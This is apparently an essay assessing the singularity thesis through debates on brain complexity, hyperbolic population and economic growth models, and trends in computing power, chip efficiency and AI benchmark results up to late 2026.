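In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 in their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science.

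They expected science to slow down instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is an extreme case because evolution has shaped each of its structures to do a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Even a complete map of the brain would not be enough to simulate it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from a diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

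In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's main answer was that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen claimed. He estimated that the genome holds only about 50 million bytes once compression removes its repetitions, and concluded that the brain's circuits must repeat a limited number of patterns many times.

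This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit has its own separate design. But the consequences of a short description can still be very hard to work out. For example, people are still discovering what follows from the rules of chess, which fit on a page.

On brain science, Allen and Greaves have done better than Kurzweil, who expected every region of the brain to be modelled within two decades. That period ended in 2025 with the work far from finished. But the complexity brake is largely out of date as a forecast about AI, because developers have built very capable systems without understanding the brain, or even understanding in detail how those systems work.

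### More computing power, but how much more ability?

Even if the research gets done and the hardware keeps improving, intelligence might improve only slightly as a result. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 study in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power used rose exponentially, while performance rose at best linearly.

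In his replies to the 1998 comments, Vinge described a similar idea, which he considered the most likely barrier to a singularity. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the best possible software performance rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. He did not claim it was true, but in the open debate he ranked a failure to manage software complexity as the second most likely outcome, after a very sudden singularity.

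If ability follows the logarithm of computing power, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of ability:

| Computing power | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in computing gives only linear growth in ability. For ability to grow exponentially, computing would have to grow double-exponentially, as Kurzweil believes it does. But even in his formula, the growing part of the logarithm takes about 57 years to double.

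Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept specifying every step of their software, but thought a singularity more likely if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods for their most powerful systems. Neural networks fit his description of biological methods quite well, so by his test a singularity now looks more likely.

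Proponents can also object to the way Thorstad measures performance. Under chess's Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. An 800-point lead means a hundred to one, and a 1,200-point lead a thousand to one. So when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Whether its ability has grown linearly or exponentially depends on whether ability means the rating or the odds, and the chess results cannot show which is the right measure.

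Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to suggest one that has grown exponentially. In a footnote, he says that intelligence could perhaps be measured with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that test how efficiently a system picks up new skills. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues (May 2025), reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent on the second version of the test. Eighteen months later the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That is very fast progress, but a test with a maximum score cannot show whether growth is exponential, and this version has almost no room left to measure further progress.

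The thesis requires better AI systems to be better at AI research, by enough to keep the cycle of improvement going. Intelligence doesn't have to rise in step with hardware on every measure. Chess ratings and weather forecasts are only indirect evidence of whether AI systems will improve at AI research by enough.

### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the thesis do not give enough evidence for it. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through dozens of rounds of improvement.

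The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could reply by referring only to design ability, but the example would then require Turing's machines to have had some, and it is not obvious that they did.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* uses an equation:

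rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion happens if optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low.

Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad considers three plausible but too weak: engineers could quickly improve the first emulation of a brain, give an AI system far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Bostrom himself expected improvements to emulations to have diminishing returns. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might be enough, and that a system might suddenly improve once it could apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad thinks these only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

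Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Dividing effort by recalcitrance then gives a growth rate proportional to I², so the growth exponent is 2. He based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity must be inversely proportional to the capacity already reached.

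Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since Bloom and colleagues found that it rose 18-fold. He is wrong to conclude from this that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, because the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed to *double* the number of transistors, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more *unit*. The number of transistors rose about three-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Recalcitrance therefore falls roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. This reduces the growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, so growth is still hyperbolic.

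Thorstad's other correction weakens the case for an intelligence explosion far more. Bostrom treated the number of transistors as if it were intelligence. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of hardware, it grew by the same amount with every doubling between 1971 and 2014, while the effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. Recalcitrance would therefore have risen 18-fold too. It would keep rising exponentially with intelligence, while effort rose only in proportion to intelligence, so the explosion would fizzle out.

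## Whether long-run history shows growth heading for a singularity

In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to world population. Thorstad drew his warning about fast growth from that curve. The historical case for a singularity also begins with it, because the human population grew faster as it got larger for most of the past two thousand years.

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the curve in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They began with a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as they multiply. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate might rise. The three collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ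 to the 1950s, and looked for the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. The growth exponent p is 2.01, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. At t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The stated margin on this date was five and a half years either way.

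The table compares the formula with the United Nations' later estimates.

| Middle of the year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The population stayed slightly ahead of the formula for three decades. In 1987, Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. On the UN's figures, the formula overtook the population at about the end of 1993. Writers disagree about the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) gives around 1993, while a blog post called *End of the world in 2026?* gives around 2000. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the population still ahead in 1994.

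But the slowdown began much earlier. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, when the formula predicted only 1.7 per cent. By 1980 the formula predicted 2.1 per cent, but the population was growing at about 1.8 per cent. The population was already so far above the formula's prediction that the slowdown didn't show in the totals for another decade or so. By 2020 the formula predicted growth of more than 15 per cent a year.

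The trend ended because birth rates fell, a possibility the authors had recognized. They wrote that holding the population steady would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and thought this would take deliberate control, such as heavy taxes on large families. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. In most countries it fell without such penalties. The population is still growing, mainly because people live longer and many of them are young. A little over eight billion people were alive on the predicted doomsday.

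Sceptics can fairly say that the curve fitted two thousand years of data, and then three more decades that its authors had not seen, without any sign that it would stop fitting. Proponents reply that it failed for a particular reason that might not apply to machines. Knowing why the curve fitted for so long helps in judging that reply.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population estimates that go back a million years. Suppose that N people with technology A, working a fixed amount of land, produce an output of AN^α. Because the land is limited, α is below 1. Before modern times, people multiplied until income per person fell to subsistence, so N could rise only when A did. In symbols, AN^(α−1) stays constant, and therefore

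growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Now suppose that each person is equally likely to think of something useful, and that everyone else can copy it. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of A is cN for some constant c. Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = cN² / (1 − α)

The growth exponent is 2, almost exactly the value from the 1960 fit. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the exponent is lower, but it can stay above 1 as long as better technology keeps increasing the population.

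Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced by the time European ships reconnected them. The regions did rank roughly in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. This evidence is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

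Output seems to have grown even faster than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that between the years 1 and 1973, world output rose roughly with the square of population. This is because the amount each person produced beyond subsistence was roughly proportional to the number of people.

None of these figures is very reliable for the distant past. Roodman quotes the compilers of the most widely used population estimates as saying that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of world output before 1800 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

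The loop broke because extra output no longer raised the number of people who might have ideas. In the past century or so, richer families have mostly chosen to have fewer children, so as technology kept improving, the extra output raised living standards instead. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) dates the change in world output to about 1955, after which growth fell below the hyperbola and became roughly exponential.

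In the richest countries, output per person had already been growing at a steady rate for much longer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in birth rates explains both this steadiness over the past 150 years and the acceleration over the 10,000 years before. If each new idea takes more effort than the last, a growing number of researchers will produce steady growth, and growth will accelerate only if the number of researchers also responds to output.

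### Jumps or a smooth curve

Hanson had questioned Vinge's idea of a singularity in 1998. In 2000, he described the same history differently, as a sequence of exponential growth modes. The growth rate is steady within each mode, then jumps much higher when the next one begins.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years |
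| Industry | about 15 years |

Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again. If another jump of similar size happened, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought intelligent machines were a plausible cause.

None of Hanson's growth modes ever reaches infinity, so his description allows enormous acceleration without a finite-time singularity. His forecast rests on only two jumps, which show that such jumps can happen but provide very little evidence about how large the next one would be or when it would come.

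Roodman, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, tested the smooth curve more carefully. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when it was about $1.6 billion a year, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. A hyperbola fitted the whole series remarkably well. But a plain hyperbola leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so he built a model in which random shocks push growth up or down and their effects carry forward. He estimated the model's parameters from the data and ran it thousands of times.

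When Roodman started the model in 10,000 BC, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527, though in some runs it happened before 3000 BC and in others it still had not happened by AD 5000. When he started it from actual output in 2019, the median year was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but the chance of it never happening was about 1 in 10^69.

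The range of 2031 to 2063 is much too narrow to treat as a forecast. It accounts for chance and for errors in estimating the model, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong, as the 1960 formula was.

Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked whether the next figure fell within the expected range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90 per cent of the simulated values, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The high figures suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break, as Hanson's modes imply. The 2015 analysis had concluded that industry made no difference to the trend, but this conclusion rested largely on a graph of 1 divided by output, which squeezes the industrial era into a thin strip near zero.

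Roodman's fitted line puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037 and implies growth of about 9 per cent a year by the end of 2026. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. Growth would have to speed up very soon for output to return to the fitted line. *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* notes that the model gives even odds of annual growth reaching 30 per cent by 2043.

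Roodman did not believe output would become infinite either. He pointed out that new inventions take time to spread, and that any such delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources to a related model, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed. In an updated version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), Roodman contrasts the 2047 date with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, as populations stop growing and poorer countries finish catching up. He concludes from this conflict only that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than its past two centuries suggest.

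### Whether machines could repair the loop

If growth stopped accelerating because more output no longer led to more people, it might accelerate again if output could produce something else that has ideas. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argued that slower population growth had in effect cancelled the singularity, and that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while adding an AI researcher means running another copy on another chip.

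Roodman uses a simple example to show why the complete loop is explosive. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If the economy keeps investing in the same proportions, each input rises by 4 in the next generation, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. In the generation after that, each input reaches 42 and output becomes 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. In rich countries, however, labour has not responded to output for a century, and without that response the acceleration is much weaker or disappears.

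Machine workers would not necessarily produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, though. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, examine the case where machines can replace people in production. Suppose each machine can build one more machine a year. Their number doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If the machines improve, so that each can build two in the second year, three in the third and four in the fourth, their number goes from 1 to 2, 6, 24 and 120. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the number is still finite at every date. If technology improves at a constant percentage rate, the result is a double exponential, the same kind of curve that Kurzweil preferred. Reaching infinity at a finite date would require the machines to speed up research as well.

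Scarce resources would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that needs land, which nobody can make more of, and in which landowners receive 5 per cent of income. Growth is then exponential again, at a rate of

(growth rate of technology) / 0.05

If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, output would grow by 20 per cent a year and double in less than four years. In an ordinary economy, where capital earns a third of income, the same improvement would raise output by 1.5 per cent a year. So even the cautious version of the argument implies a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

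This argument assumes that machines can do nearly all the work, because otherwise the work left to people becomes a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek think the assumption will probably hold eventually, because if wages keep rising, a machine that can do any job at a fixed cost will one day be cheaper than a person, even if the machine never improves. That is a good argument that the loop can be repaired, but it doesn't tell us when.

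The population record is decent evidence that growth accelerates when output can produce more minds, but poor evidence that growth is accelerating now. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which AI research improves software in randomly timed steps. In the paper's words, hyperbolic growth has returned "as a hypothesis about software". Testing that hypothesis requires separate measurements of whether the feedback in software research is strong enough to produce such growth.

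### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's historical evidence goes back much further than population figures. His chart runs from the origin of life through the first mammals, the first humans, farming, writing and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next to follow, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line heading towards zero, so important events seem to arrive faster and faster.

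A list of important events tends to produce this line whether or not history accelerates, because people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. Suppose a historian lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have drawn the same line, heading for 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly made this point in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

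The trend also depends on how events are grouped. The chart treats the telephone, electricity and radio as a single event. If they were counted separately, the gaps would get longer at that point, from about twenty years between the telephone and radio to about fifty between radio and the electronic computer. Using a different selection of events, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins calculated in 1983 that human "mindsteps" would arrive in 2021, 2045 and 2051 and reach their limit in 2053. So many independent lists probably converge on the near future because the people who compiled them lived close to it.

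Kurzweil responded by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and they all gave much the same line. This rules out the suspicion that he picked the events to suit himself, but the bias remains because every list-maker shares it.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled these lists for his own work, became one of the chart's main critics. He argued that natural growth follows S-curves and that the milestones fit one about as well as they fit an exponential. If they do follow an S-curve, the rate of change was near its peak around the start of the twenty-first century and would then decline. Jonathan Huebner, another physicist, found that the number of important innovations per person peaked in 1873. But these conclusions also depend on which events someone chose to list. Historians may not yet know which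 recent inventions are important, which would make innovation seem to decline.

Some acceleration over billions of years is still very likely, since more seems to have happened in the past thousand years of human history than in a typical million years of bacterial evolution. But the chart cannot establish the rate of acceleration or the date when the gaps between events would shrink to zero. Population and output are better evidence because people and tonnes of wheat are counted by the same rule however long ago they existed.

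### Growth now

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would look like if a singularity were on its way. In his model, the price of computing keeps falling and businesses replace other inputs with computers. If those inputs are easy enough to replace, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up. Productivity and wages should then rise faster and faster. Owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, information technology should make up more of the capital stock, and consumers should spend a larger share of their money on information.

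Most of these tests came out negative. Capital's share of income was rising, as was information technology's share of capital, but Nordhaus calculated that at the rates of the time both shares would take about a century to reach the levels his model required.

Recent American figures show a similar pattern, with larger numbers. Output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which covers the same release, reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Growth was faster between 1995 and 2004. Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0 per cent over the year, so the wage test is still negative.

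The tests for capital are more favourable to the thesis. Labour's share of output has fallen to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 per cent of US output, or $840 billion a year, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), while other private investment has fallen as a share of output. Nordhaus's estimate of a century is probably out of date, because it extended much slower trends. But the changes so far are in how income and investment are distributed, and growth itself has hardly changed.

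AI's contribution to the rise in productivity is also doubtful. Output per hour can rise without better technology if businesses have more equipment or work their staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that tries to remove these effects. It grew by just 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026. A single year of such a measure is noisy, but economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached a compatible conclusion by a different method. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity was small so far and that most of the recent pickup began before generative AI spread. They still expect the eventual effect to be large.

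In November 2026, Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate AI's contribution to US output. By the third quarter, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of output, but this extra spending had raised output by only about 0.3 per cent. Most of the difference is because about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Including the stock market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

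This 0.6 per cent comes from spending on AI, and a boom in building hotels would raise output in the same way. The singularity thesis depends instead on AI making the economy more productive. Furman left that effect out of the calculation and calls the signs of it so far "debatable and not large". His best guess, reported by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, rather than to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley expect. He thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to gain much from AI, and that others have hired people to experiment with it and are less productive for now.

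Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh is more hopeful. In a speech reported in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026), he said that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. This is Kremer's mechanism with machines in place of people. Growth that settled at a higher rate would make the country much richer, but it would still be exponential.

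These statistics are good evidence that no economic singularity has begun, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion would start inside a few AI companies, and their better research would not raise productivity elsewhere until other businesses had bought the results and learned to use them.

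## Whether computing power and AI have kept to the forecasts

Several of the best-known advocates of the singularity thesis predicted when machines would match or exceed human intelligence, and some of those dates have passed.

| Forecast | Date | What the date rested on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | the speed of computers and the cost of imitating neurons | passed, and wrong |
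| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | the trend in computer hardware | open, and hard to judge because the event is loosely defined |
| Yudkowsky (1996): the Singularity | about 2025 | computers doubling in power every 18 months until they match a brain | passed, and wrong |
| Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI | 2029 | the price of computing and progress in modelling the brain | open |
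| Kurzweil (2005): the Singularity | 2045 | machines' total computing power, compared with that of all human brains | open |

Good was too optimistic about hardware as well as intelligence. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but commercial processors first ran at that speed in 2000.

Yudkowsky's letter is a more useful test because it separates the hardware from what was supposed to follow. Going from the 10^12 operations a second of 1996 to the brain's supposed 10^17 takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years. That puts the hardware in 2021, with the runaway taking three more years. The hardware came early, in 2018, when the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee performed 1.2 × 10^17 calculations a second. Three years later, computing power had not gone to infinity, because a computer as fast as a brain could not yet do a human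 researcher's work. Yudkowsky himself had called the argument implausible, so its failure is better evidence against the assumption that speed brings ability than against his considered views.

Vinge's deadline is four years away, but people may not agree on whether he was right. A machine that proves theorems no mathematician could prove has greater-than-human intelligence in one sense, even if it is worse than a competent employee at ordinary office work. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI is hard to judge for the same reason. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the company's GPT-6 Astra model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and do most economically valuable work better than people can. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6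 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the company has not formally claimed to have reached it.

### How much computing a brain does

Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a brain, because nobody knows which details of the brain's activity matter. The usual method is to multiply three numbers: the connections between neurons, the signals each connection receives per second, and the calculations needed to imitate one signal. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used 10^14 to 10^15 connections, 0.1 to 1 signal a second and 1 to 100 calculations per signal. These give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second. After using other methods as well, Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more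 than 10^21.

Moravec (1998), in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing a program needs to do the retina's job of detecting edges and motion, then scaled this up to the whole brain instead of counting the brain's signals. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing needed for a harder task, simulating one particular brain. Their figures depend on how much detail the simulation includes.

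| Estimate | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec, scaling up from the retina | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, counting signals | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, reproducing what each brain region does | 10^16 |
| Yudkowsky's letter (no working given) | 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating the signals of every neuron | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, adding the electrical activity inside neurons | 10^22 |
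| Sandberg and Bostrom, adding their chemistry | 10^25 |

In September 2026, the largest AI data center operating was Colossus 2, whose computing equipment had a power capacity of 946 megawatts, according to the research group Epoch AI (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). A recent Nvidia chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. That much power could therefore run nearly half a million such chips, which together would perform about 10^21 calculations a second.

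The data centre's computing speed is a million times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and ten thousand times the one in Yudkowsky's letter. It also matches the most pessimistic estimate from Vinge's 1992 workshop, that computers fell short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. The fastest computers then managed roughly 10^11 calculations a second, which implied about 10^21 for the brain. Only the two most detailed kinds of brain simulation would need more than the data centre can provide. However, it uses as much power as 47 million brains, at 20 watts each.

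Even a millionfold difference between two estimates of the brain's computing power moves the date when computers match it by only about 18 years. The fastest computer passed 10^15 calculations a second in 2008 and 10^17 in 2018, and the largest data centre now performs about 10^21, though on simpler arithmetic.

Kurzweil forecast the price of computing power, and his forecast has held up less well. His formula predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second in 2023. A top gaming graphics card then cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 1.6 × 10^14 16-bit calculations a second, so $1,000 bought about a hundredth of what he predicted. That was still enough to match a human brain by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

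The rate of improvement is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's forecast. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI finding that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 21 months. Kurzweil's formula predicts that it should by now be doubling in less than eleven months. If growth continued at 49 per cent a year from the 2023 level, $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2092, instead of in 2049 as he forecast.

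### What replaced smaller transistors

Until about 2005, engineers who shrank a transistor could also lower its voltage. A new chip could hold twice as many transistors, run them faster and use about the same power. Then voltages got close to the point where transistors leak too much current, and clock speeds levelled off at a few billion pulses a second. Transistors have kept shrinking, but more slowly and at greater expense.

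Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes to take over, but specialised chips did instead. An AI model spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, so designers can fill a chip with multipliers and leave out much of what a general-purpose processor needs. They can also use shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers takes up roughly a quarter of the area of one that multiplies 16-bit numbers, and AI models usually work nearly as well with the shorter ones. Heffernan credits these changes, more than denser transistors, for the recent growth in chip performance. One study he cites found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years.

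So Kurzweil was right that growth would outlast the old method, but its replacement also has limits. Designers have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones for some purposes, and can halve the length only twice more before reaching a single bit. They can also specialise a chip for AI only once, although they can keep refining it.

The rest of the growth comes from buying more chips. The computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rising about 1.6-fold. Energy efficiency improves only about 1.34-fold a year, so their power use has to rise almost 1.9-fold a year. If the largest data centre's power use grew at that rate from 946 megawatts, it would reach nearly 12 gigawatts by 2030, the output of about a dozen large nuclear reactors.

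Money also limits the growth of computing power. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made capital investments of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Their investment over the first nine months equalled 2.3 per cent of US output. Three more doublings would take it to about 18 per cent, which is hard to imagine unless AI also makes the economy much larger. One of Kurzweil's derivations of double-exponential growth assumes that spending keeps rising this way.

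Growth in AI computing power has already slowed. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Luke Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total in use has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Measured by peak 8-bit calculations, however, it grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. These rates are still well above the doubling every two years that Moore's law describes, but they have been falling, while the law of accelerating returns requires them to rise.

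The same chips give a more favourable picture when measured by how many AI agents they could run at once. Jason Li estimated this for the world's chips in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. An agent working on a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, so its speed depends on the chip's memory and connections as well as its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes in its model that each request draws on 262,000 stored tokens (pieces of words) and adds about 1,000. Under these assumptions, Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of the older H200, though the GB300's lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller.

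This matters to the singularity thesis because agents do the work in the feedback loop. The estimate is theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the work. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next generation of Nvidia chips should improve on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold.

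### From computing power to ability

If hardware reached the brain's level years ago, its speed alone cannot explain when AI became capable. The total amount of computing used in learning may be a better comparison. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 calculations a second performs 10^24 by the age of thirty, and at 10^17 a second the total is 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations. By this measure, developers reached the human range only in the 2020s. The comparison is rough, since a child learns very differently from a language model and starts with a brain already shaped by evolution.

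The most impressive results since then are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems, and a version for the proof-checking program Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it. Experts had tried and failed for decades to solve both problems, so these results answer the doubt, at least for mathematics, that more computing power brings only small gains in ability.

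AI systems have also improved at learning unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, a system enters a game-like world without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the worlds. The best AI models scored under 1 per cent when the foundation launched the test in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November.

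Those two scores come from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in which a model can keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, which deletes the reasoning after every move, the scores were 62.7 and 70.3 per cent. Since people remember what they have just tried, the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard one is better for comparing different companies' models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra also needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people did, on average. The foundation warns that success does not prove general intelligence, because the test's worlds are closed and follow fixed rules.

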